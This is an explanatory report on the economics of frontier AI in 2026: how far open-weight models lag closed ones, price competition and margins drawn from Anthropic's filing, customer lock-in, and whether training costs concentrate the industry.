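Developers can also tune their models to public tests. They may fail to remove the test questions from the training data, or they may train on large numbers of similar tasks, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy. They can do much less of this if they have never seen the questions, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar work.

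Private tests may exaggerate the lag, though. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese model through another hosting company instead of sending the questions to its developer. If that company sets the model up badly, it scores lower than it should. OpenAI has also had access to many of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and any advantage this gave its models would make the lag look longer. Still, the difference between four to six months and eight to ten is large enough that some of it is likely to be real.

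All these estimates leave out unreleased models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also considered that Anthropic may have finished training the model behind Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it went on sale. In that case, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which matched Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5's release, did so 289 days after Anthropic finished training. Open-weight developers also finish their models some time before publishing them, so the true lag is longer than estimated only by the extra time that closed developers wait. Closed developers probably do wait longer, since they often spend months on safety tests, but outsiders can rarely check.

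It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months seen during most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had "broadly held" since July, with Kimi matching a closed model from June. Cloutier and colleagues found that the catch-up time had halved with each era, but they had only three eras and chose where each began. The analysis of 17 tests found instead that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. The safest reading is that open-weight models have stayed within a year of closed ones since 2024, and usually within about six months.

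### How long one closed developer stays ahead of another

The leading closed developers are much closer to each other than to the open-weight developers. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 at 166. In early 2026, the average gap between open-weight and closed models was 8 points.

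The best models now keep their lead only briefly because new ones come out often. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first of the three eras. A big company can still fall behind for a while, as Google did after February.

Models with different abilities can end up with similar scores once most of them can answer nearly every question on a test. The best score on the IKEA test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so the test may soon stop distinguishing the leading models. Harder tests then separate the scores again, which is why Cloutier and colleagues found a new gap at the start of each era.

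### China and the United States

People often confuse the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones with China's lag behind the United States. The two are similar now because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

According to Epoch AI, American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. The best Chinese models, open or closed, trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. This average is longer than Epoch AI's estimates of the open-weight lag partly because it includes the early years, when the best open-weight models were American too. In the analysis of 17 tests, Chinese open-weight models were well behind open-weight models as a whole until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Since then, the two groups have performed almost the same.

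The leading American open-weight model is now Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December 2026. It scored 323 on Raschka's index, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before his count on 3 December. By the same count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A company or government that will only use American models therefore has to accept a downloadable model that is about three months further behind than Kimi.

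If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the lag between American and Chinese models would stay the same, but open-weight models would probably fall further behind. Kimi would remain available, but new open-weight models would come mainly from American open-weight developers, who are now about six months behind. So far, Chinese developers do not seem to have withheld models much better than the ones they publish. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149, three points below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

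### Do equal scores make models interchangeable?

Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 make a good comparison because their general scores were almost equal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put them two points apart on another Artificial Analysis index in September. Kimi led in building websites and scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, compared with 88.8 for the leading closed model. But Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as writing reports.

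Elo ratings turn the results of direct comparisons into a score. A lead of 92 points means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work to Kimi's about 63% of the time. A buyer would certainly notice the difference, but might accept it for a much lower price. Much of Mozilla's data comes from the developers themselves. Mozilla supports open-weight models, so it had little reason to exaggerate Fable 5's lead.

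Similarly, Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it.

Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving six models 11 tasks its employees do, including making graphics, writing short research reports and designing experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even on those. Some of that gap is the ordinary lag of open-weight models, since Epoch AI compared the best models of each kind, not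 models with equal scores. When Epoch AI tested six models again in November, none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*.

Customers often treat open-weight and closed AI models as substitutes. Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers found that 79% used open-weight models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Only 17% said that open-weight models did not perform well enough. More complained about computing costs, security and maintenance, and open-weight models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers, at least eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight, though its customers are probably more willing to switch than most.

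Both findings make sense if models are interchangeable for some tasks but not others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla calculated from METR's data that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind the best closed models, which could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Both kinds of model usually succeed on short tasks and fail on very long ones, and Mozilla estimated that the difference mattered most for tasks of eight to twelve hours. Many customers never ask for anything that long, so for them the models may already be interchangeable. As models improve, the lead will matter on longer tasks.

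### From the frontier to a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. If that still holds, a home computer in December 2026 can run a model that scores about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Small models are still far behind the newest ones. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that ran on a single graphics processor was 23 index points below the top model, while the best one that fit on a single server was 10 points below.

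There is therefore a period, often several months long, when anyone can download a model as good as a recent frontier model but few people can run it at home. During that period, governments can still act through the companies that host these models.

Closed models' lead matters less once an open-weight model is good enough for a particular crime. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that had been published in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. The model worked out the flaws and produced attacks that needed one click from the victim, for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimated that closed models were six or seven months ahead of it in hacking. That lead helps Firefox's users only if defenders have used the better models in that time to find flaws and get fixes out sooner.

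## Are AI prices falling to cost, and who keeps a margin?

The price of a given level of AI ability has recently been falling by more than 90% a year, but the newest models stay expensive for months. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them, so prices have not fallen to that cost. Anthropic spent most of the difference on computing for research. The companies that rent out computing have so far kept wider margins than the developers.

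### Last year's ability and this year's model

A task that cost 79 cents with GPT-5 at its release in August 2025 cost about 2 cents with a newer model by the end of October 2026, according to *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) by the software company Village. Village adds that a tenfold price drop used to take more than a year and now takes months.

Customers who always want the best model have saved much less. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the prices of leading models at two dates eighteen months apart. Developers charge separately for input, the text a customer sends, and output, the text the model writes.

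| Date | Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 3.00 | 15.00 |
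| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 1.40 | 4.40 |

The highest output price fell only from $60 to $50. Customers got a far better model for the money, but a company that upgraded to each new top model benefited little from the price drop that Village measured.

The total bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses to reach an answer. Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Kimi K3 used about 130 million of them on Artificial Analysis's tests, twice the typical number. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol.

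### The price cuts of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the newest models became cheaper too. On 22 September, Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the cost of the previous versions for its top business customers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day and said it cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. xAI had launched Grok 4.7 as good value for money the day before, and the new releases removed much of its advantage. A month later Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, so the cuts reached the best models.

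*A Change in AI Strategy*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), suggested that AI models had just become commodities. It cited data from Ramp, a spending-management company, showing that token use had risen by 50% and prices had fallen by 41% since July. These figures imply that spending fell by more than a tenth (1.5 × 0.59 ≈ 0.89). Token use would have had to rise by about 70% to keep spending level.

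Mills reports the opposite from Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that cheaper tokens were increasing total spending. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises as it gets cheaper. Ramp's customers are only part of the market, and a few months is too short a time to know which pattern will last. Tunguz thought that price cuts had helped OpenAI almost catch up with Anthropic, but he relied on annualised revenue of about $70 billion for OpenAI. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company has since reported about $50 billion.

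### How two sellers can drive a price down to cost

Suppose two companies sell equally good models, and producing a million tokens costs each of them $1. Customers want a trillion tokens a month and will pay up to $3 per million. If both companies charge $3, they split the market and each makes $1 million a month. If one of them drops its price to $2.90, it takes every customer and makes $1.9 million, while the other makes nothing. The other company then does better by charging $2.80, and so on. The cutting stops when both charge $1, because a company that went lower would lose money on every token, and one that raised its price would lose its customers to the other.

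The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this argument in 1883. Economists call it the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to produce a price one would expect from hundreds. It depends on several conditions:

- The products must be the same. If some customers think one model is worth 50 cents more, its maker can charge them up to 50 cents more.
- The sellers' costs must be the same. If one company spends $1.20 per million tokens and the other $1, the cheaper one can charge $1.19 and keep 19 cents.
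- Each seller must be able to serve everyone. If each can produce only 600 billion tokens a month, a company that stays at $3 still sells the 400 billion its competitor can't supply, and makes $800,000.
- Customers must know the prices and be able to switch at no cost.
- The sellers must not keep prices high together. They could do so without an agreement if each expects the other to match any cut the next day, because a cut would then bring one good day and a thinner margin afterwards.

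### Does selling tokens meet the conditions?

Narayanan and Kapur base their commodity trap on the claim that selling inference comes unusually close to meeting all the conditions under which competition pushes prices down to cost. Hundreds of public tests let customers see how similar the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are, while Apple avoids competing on things customers can measure, such as processor speed. The developers' costs are similar because new training methods spread quickly. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas railways often had a local monopoly. Models just behind the frontier would undercut any attempt to keep prices high, and routing software makes switching easy.

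The condition on capacity is clearly not met at present. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Narayanan and Kapur expect such shortages to pass, as they did in earlier industries. Investment in American railways returned an estimated 15% a year up to 1860, but the network later caught up with demand and many railways went bankrupt. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies increased capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared.

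Costs may also differ more than Narayanan and Kapur suggest. Village thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may produce tokens more cheaply than most open-weight developers because they serve far more customers and because Google uses its own chips.

Their prediction is about a later stage, when bigger training runs no longer produce much better models and developers can stop spending their revenue on the next run. The prediction is hard to test now, because its proponents can attribute any healthy margin to the transition to that stage.

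They also calculate how much the industry would have to sell if margins became thin. They cite projections that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn back $4 trillion over five years, companies would need profits of $800 billion a year, which would require annual sales of $16 trillion at a net margin of 5%. Earning back $8 trillion would require $32 trillion a year, or about a quarter of today's world economy. At the 39% operating margin of Amazon's cloud business, annual sales of about $2 trillion to $4 trillion would be enough.

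The calculation probably overstates the problem. Net margin is what remains after subtracting all costs, including wear on equipment, so an airline with a 4% net margin has already covered the cost of its planes, and an AI company with a 5% net margin would have covered the cost of its data centres. The calculation is right only if the 5% is a margin over running costs alone. That could happen in a severe price war, when companies keep selling as long as they can pay for electricity and staff.

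### Do customers switch?

The marketplace OpenRouter is a useful test of margins because its customers can switch models easily. Taboga cites a study of its data from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models that performed about 90% as well. The study estimated that moving work to open-weight models could save about $25 billion a year worldwide. Test scores don't explain the large premium for closed models, and Taboga suggests customers were paying for reliability and easy integration, and to avoid the trouble of moving.

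The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. Their weekly use still nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because OpenRouter's total grew from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion. Their share of spending probably fell much less than their share of tokens. At 2025's average prices, and if all the other models were open-weight, their 23% of tokens would account for about 70% of spending.

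Some customers have switched entirely to cheaper models. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek.

Some companies divide their work, sending hard requests to a frontier model and easy ones to a cheaper one. Tunguz reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s as companies made smaller models their default. Some companies sort their requests with specialised models that cost as little as $0.04 per million input tokens. Even OpenAI has begun reselling other developers' open-weight models through Baseten, a hosting company. Routing makes developers compete for each request, and the owner of the routing software decides which developer gets it.

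### Closed models win back the cheap end

Since July, closed developers have become much more competitive on price. Village estimated each model's ability from public test results and its cost per task from what testers had paid. It then found the most capable model a customer could buy at each of 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. An open-weight model was the best choice for 41% of the budgets at the end of June 2026, 20% at the end of September and 3% on 31 October.

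That was the lowest share since Village's data began in early 2024. The highest was 52%, in September 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap model. After each such peak, the share fell by about half or more by the next quarter because closed developers released cheaper models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, and Anthropic with Claude Haiku 5.5.

Village suggests that closed developers can make good small models quickly by training them on the answers of their own best models, a method called distillation. Their terms of service generally forbid competitors to train models on those answers.

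The result depends partly on Village's choices. A wider range of budgets, from 0.3% to ten times GPT-5's cost, raises the open-weight share to 16%. The estimates also use hosted-service prices, but a company with its own hardware may be able to run an open-weight model for less. They predate the release of the weights for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. If the past pattern holds, open-weight models could regain many of the budgets within a quarter through one cheap release.

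Closed developers won these budgets partly by cutting prices, so the result isn't evidence that they can charge what they like. It does suggest that a price war need not favour open-weight models, because large closed developers can afford low prices.

### What the companies earn

The best evidence on margins is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was therefore about 85%. Makers of business software have earned gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

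Gross margin excludes research costs. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in total, or 55% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn puts research alone at $9.7 billion, which is hard to reconcile with that total. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had an operating margin of 10% after salaries and other costs, excluding employees' share awards and a very large paper loss on notes that convert into shares.

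Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the change to the extra computing the company rented. Revenue rose 47% between the two quarters, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks one cause was that its models had become weaker compared with its competitors'. If he is right, customers respond quickly to quality, which limits how long a high margin can last.

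OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It lost about $1.09 for each dollar of sales, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. These losses include the cost of training and research, so they don't show that OpenAI sells tokens below cost.

The two companies' combined sales were running at about $108 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the $16 trillion in Narayanan and Kapur's calculation, and about 5% of the $2 trillion that would be enough at Amazon's margin. Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, so the industry as a whole is closer to those targets than these two companies are.

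### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices are another clue to who might lose if models become interchangeable. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share price changes after two Chinese open-weight releases. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly from 24 to 27 January, after people had tried it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and prices reacted almost immediately, so he measured from 15 to 17 July. The figures are changes between the closing prices on the first and last day of each period.

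| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, large American companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia, AI chips | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax, Chinese AI developer | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu, developer of the GLM models | not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga thinks investors concluded from DeepSeek's very low reported training cost that AI would need fewer chips. That conclusion was wrong, at least at first. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

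Kimi K3 was not cheap for an open-weight model, and it was not reported to be cheap to train. Its release added another seller of nearly the best models, and the companies that lost most were those that sold similar models and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until then. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but it has income from its cloud business and online shops. Contracts that let traders bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, respectively.

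This is roughly what the Bertrand argument predicts, but it is weak evidence. There are only two events, and Taboga did not try to separate the effect of the releases from other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) covers a larger sample of 47 releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He studied American government bonds because their interest rates partly reflect what investors expect of the economy. From 15 trading days before a typical closed release to 15 days after it, long-term interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points. They rose by about as much around open-weight releases. Investors seem to expect different things from the two kinds of model, but the study can't show what. Its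 results for technology shares were too noisy to show who investors think will profit.

### Who could keep the margin?

Narayanan and Kapur think developers' best hope is to sell products built on their models, not tokens alone. Early examples are ChatGPT and Claude Code, which are harder for customers to replace than the underlying models. The most ambitious version is a "digital worker", an agent that works alongside a company's staff, and they see Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first. Developers could then compete for the money companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. An agent that knew how every team worked would be very hard to replace, and customers may refuse to depend on one for that reason. Microsoft and Google also already sell software to most of the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic want to reach.

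About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. A developer can also charge by the token for an application, so this share doesn't show how far Anthropic has moved away from selling bare tokens.

The margin could also go to the companies that supply chips and computing. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 support this. Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on serving customers and close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

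A shortage of computing can help both developers and suppliers. It protects developers because no competitor has the capacity to take all their customers. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis argued that Anthropic had pricing power and strong gross margins, and Narayanan and Kapur report that the firm expects scarce computing to keep developers' margins high. But suppliers can also charge developers more for computing. Anthropic's loss in the third quarter, after it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, suggests this is happening.

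Suppliers are also better protected than Anthropic if demand falls. Anthropic's October filing listed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully calculates that it can't cancel about 70% of that amount. Its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If the shortage ends and token prices fall, Anthropic will still owe its suppliers for the contracts it can't cancel.

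The firms that use AI might gain most, as the users of railways, electricity and fibre-optic cables did. In The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, conference speakers said that cheaper models let businesses hold down their bills while getting at least as much from AI as before. Nicholas Carr's argument about computing suggests that these firms may not keep the gain for long. If every firm in an industry can buy the same models, competition will make them pass the savings on to their customers.

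Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, whom Narayanan and Kapur mention, expect hardware suppliers and the firms that apply AI models to share the gains, leaving little for developers. The financial accounts published so far fit the first half of that forecast. Amazon's cloud business has an operating margin of 39%, while Anthropic is close to breaking even and OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue.

### What could keep customers from leaving?

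Developers will find it easier to keep a margin if it is hard for customers to switch. Narayanan and Kapur describe most of the mechanisms below, and Taboga adds legal guarantees. Some of the weak points are inferences from how the products work.

| What holds the customer | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Stored work | Chat histories, documents and custom tools build up inside one product | Most business records are in other companies' systems, such as Salesforce and SAP, and open standards could make AI products easier to swap |
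| Add-ons | Outside developers' add-ons attract more customers, who attract more developers | OpenAI's GPT store failed, and Claude's plugins are too thin to keep anyone |
| Training on customers' data | The model gets better at one industry's work | Businesses have been reluctant to allow it, though one willing firm in each industry might be enough |
| Contracts | Customers get discounts for long terms or minimum spending | Large buyers can insist on a right to leave, and competition authorities can easily spot the terms |
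| Bundling | Microsoft and Google include AI in office software, so it seems free | OpenAI and Anthropic have no such software to include it in |
| Habits and skills | Staff learn one product and get worse at working without AI | Much of the skill may carry over to a similar product |
| Attachment | Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and it had to bring the model back | People are attached to one model, and developers replace models often |
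| Reputation | Customers can't easily check the quality of writing or advice, so they stay with a name they trust | A visible failure can destroy that trust |
| Legal guarantees | Banks and hospitals need a supplier they can hold responsible | A hosting company can offer similar guarantees for an open-weight model |

Keeping a customer is only worth much if the developer can then charge more. One way to do that is to charge for results, for example with a fee for every customer complaint an AI system resolves. But developers can't yet measure results well inside other companies, and both sides could cheat. A customer might put several problems into one complaint, and a developer might close complaints without solving them.

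Taboga also discusses the private data that developers collect as people use and correct their models, which can improve the next model. A competitor may be able to overcome this advantage by asking the model millions of questions and training on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Copying a model works less well for long tasks, because the copy learns what the original does when things go right but not how it recovers from mistakes. If the copy has a 1% chance of leaving the original's path at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred (1 − 0.99^T for T steps). Taboga concludes that nobody yet knows how long private data will protect a developer.

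Experience with a supplier's AI model can also tie a customer to that supplier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a mathematical model of a developer, a company that builds a product on the developer's AI model, and a competitor that arrives later. As the company learns how the AI model behaves, it can adapt it more cheaply, and it would lose some of that advantage by switching.

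If this learning is weak, the developer does best by charging a high fee while it can and letting the customer leave. If it is strong, the developer starts with a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay. Price cuts like those of autumn 2026 can therefore be a way to lock customers in as well as a sign of a price war. The strategy works less well if customers can reuse what they have learned on a competitor's model.

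## Does the cost of training keep the frontier to a few firms?

Only about five companies have the computing power that the most capable models need, yet open-weight models still catch up with theirs within months, because matching a level of capability takes much less computing than reaching it first. A leader's profit therefore depends on how long its lead lasts. AI might make that lead permanent by speeding up its own developer's research, but the evidence for that is mixed.

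### One training run and a year of research

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* takes these figures from Epoch AI's estimates, which run to July 2026. Ten years ago the record was under $1 million.

A tenfold rise in a little over three years means the record cost roughly doubled each year. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates of faster earlier growth, with spending on frontier runs tripling every year for 15 years and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra costing $130 million in 2023. At that rate, a run in 2026 would cost about $3.5 billion. Either growth has slowed or the biggest recent runs cost more than outsiders know, which is quite possible because developers seldom publish the figures.

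Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on a small scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on this earlier work with spending on final runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

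| Company | Period | Research computing, including final runs | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

The costs of the final runs are rough estimates. Denain and Wu divide the number of calculations in a run by the speed of the chips to get chip-hours, then multiply by the hourly rent. For example, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. An Nvidia H800 chip does at most 989 trillion a second. If the chips ran at a quarter of that speed and rented for $2 an hour, the run took about 4.5 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for speed and rent give a cost of about $5 million to $22 million.

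Company-wide spending is far larger. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total costs of about $9.7 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026.

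AI data centres are expensive even for the richest companies. A one-gigawatt centre costs about $38 billion to build. In June, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of 2026, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash their businesses bring in.

### Why a large one-off cost favours few producers

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into training the general model, adapting it to particular uses, and running it. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so a model that costs $6 billion to train costs $60 per customer for a developer with 100 million customers and $600 for one with 10 million. The same model can check computer code, plan holidays and edit letters, which spreads the cost over many industries. A developer with fewer customers has to charge each of them more or accept a worse model.

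The cost of training also limits how many developers can survive. Suppose customers together pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $6 billion a year. The market can then support at most five developers. If that surplus rises to $40 billion but the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $20 billion, the market can support at most two. An industry is a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. Korinek and Vipra saw growing pressure toward natural monopoly, but they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

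The evidence since 2023 is mixed. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4, and xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. Yet by then Microsoft, Amazon and Google had hired away the founders of three smaller developers, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, in deals that resembled takeovers. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying competitive was an important reason for these deals.

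Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reach the same conclusion from a different argument in *Old Moats for New Models*. They begin with the economist David Teece's claim that an inventor can profit by keeping the invention secret or by controlling the other things needed to sell it, which he called complementary assets. Secrecy is hard to maintain in AI. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, patents protect such ideas poorly, and engineers change jobs. Some craft knowledge is hard to pass on, but Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj don't expect it to keep competitors out for long.

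Competitors cannot copy computing power as they can copy a published model. In 2024 Meta was assembling 350,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 billion, to train its Llama models. Although anyone could download those models, Meta alone could decide what to train next. Azoulay and his co-authors also list private data, the equipment for serving customers and user feedback as advantages for established firms. They compare the likely outcome to the smartphone market, where newcomers write apps for systems that a few companies control. They also cite insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than twenty years after their patents on its formulation expired.

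They allowed for one exception, a "rogue" technology giant that gives models away to help its other businesses. They had Meta in mind. Other companies now share this role, and some of them are not giants.

### How many months does a leader need?

The following figures are invented. A developer spends $6 billion on a model, including the research behind it. The model earns $1.5 billion a month above its running costs until somebody releases an equally good open-weight model, and nothing after that. With a four-month lead, the developer breaks even. With two months it loses $3 billion, and with seven it makes a profit of $4.5 billion.

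The lead needed to break even is the cost divided by the monthly earnings, so doubling the cost doubles the lead the developer needs.

| Cost of the model | Result with a two-month lead | Four months | Seven months | Lead needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $0 | +$3 billion | +$7.5 billion | 2 months |
| $6 billion | −$3 billion | $0 | +$4.5 billion | 4 months |
| $12 billion | −$9 billion | −$6 billion | −$1.5 billion | 8 months |
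| $24 billion | −$21 billion | −$18 billion | −$13.5 billion | 16 months |

Estimates of the real open-weight lag run from about two months to ten. Over that range, the result for the $6 billion model goes from a $3 billion loss to a $9 billion profit. The assumed earnings are plausible. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded the direct cost of serving its customers by about $2.3 billion a month, though that came from several models.

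If costs keep quadrupling every year, as Anthropic's computing bill has, a four-month lead will pay for next year's model only if monthly earnings also quadruple. Such growth can't continue for many years. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers still use a minority of the world's AI computing, so their use can grow faster than chip production. Once they use most of it, they will have to slow down or the world will have to build far more chips.

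The illustration makes the developer's position look worse than it is, because customers rarely all leave at once. If the developer kept a third of its earnings for six months after the open-weight release, it would collect another $3 billion and need only a two-month lead to break even. Some of the research would also help with the next model. But a closed competitor may match the model long before an open-weight developer does.

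### Why followers spend less

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Some of what followers need is public or soon becomes public. Researchers publish papers, share gossip and move between companies, and a competitor that knows something is possible can concentrate on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. DeepSeek R1 may have needed about a tenth of o1's training computation, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

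Computation also gets cheaper. In the trend that Korinek and Vipra cite, the computation used in frontier training runs grew 4.1-fold a year while spending grew about 3.1-fold, so the price of a given amount of computation fell by about a quarter each year. A company that trains a similar model a year later pays less even if it learns nothing from the leader.

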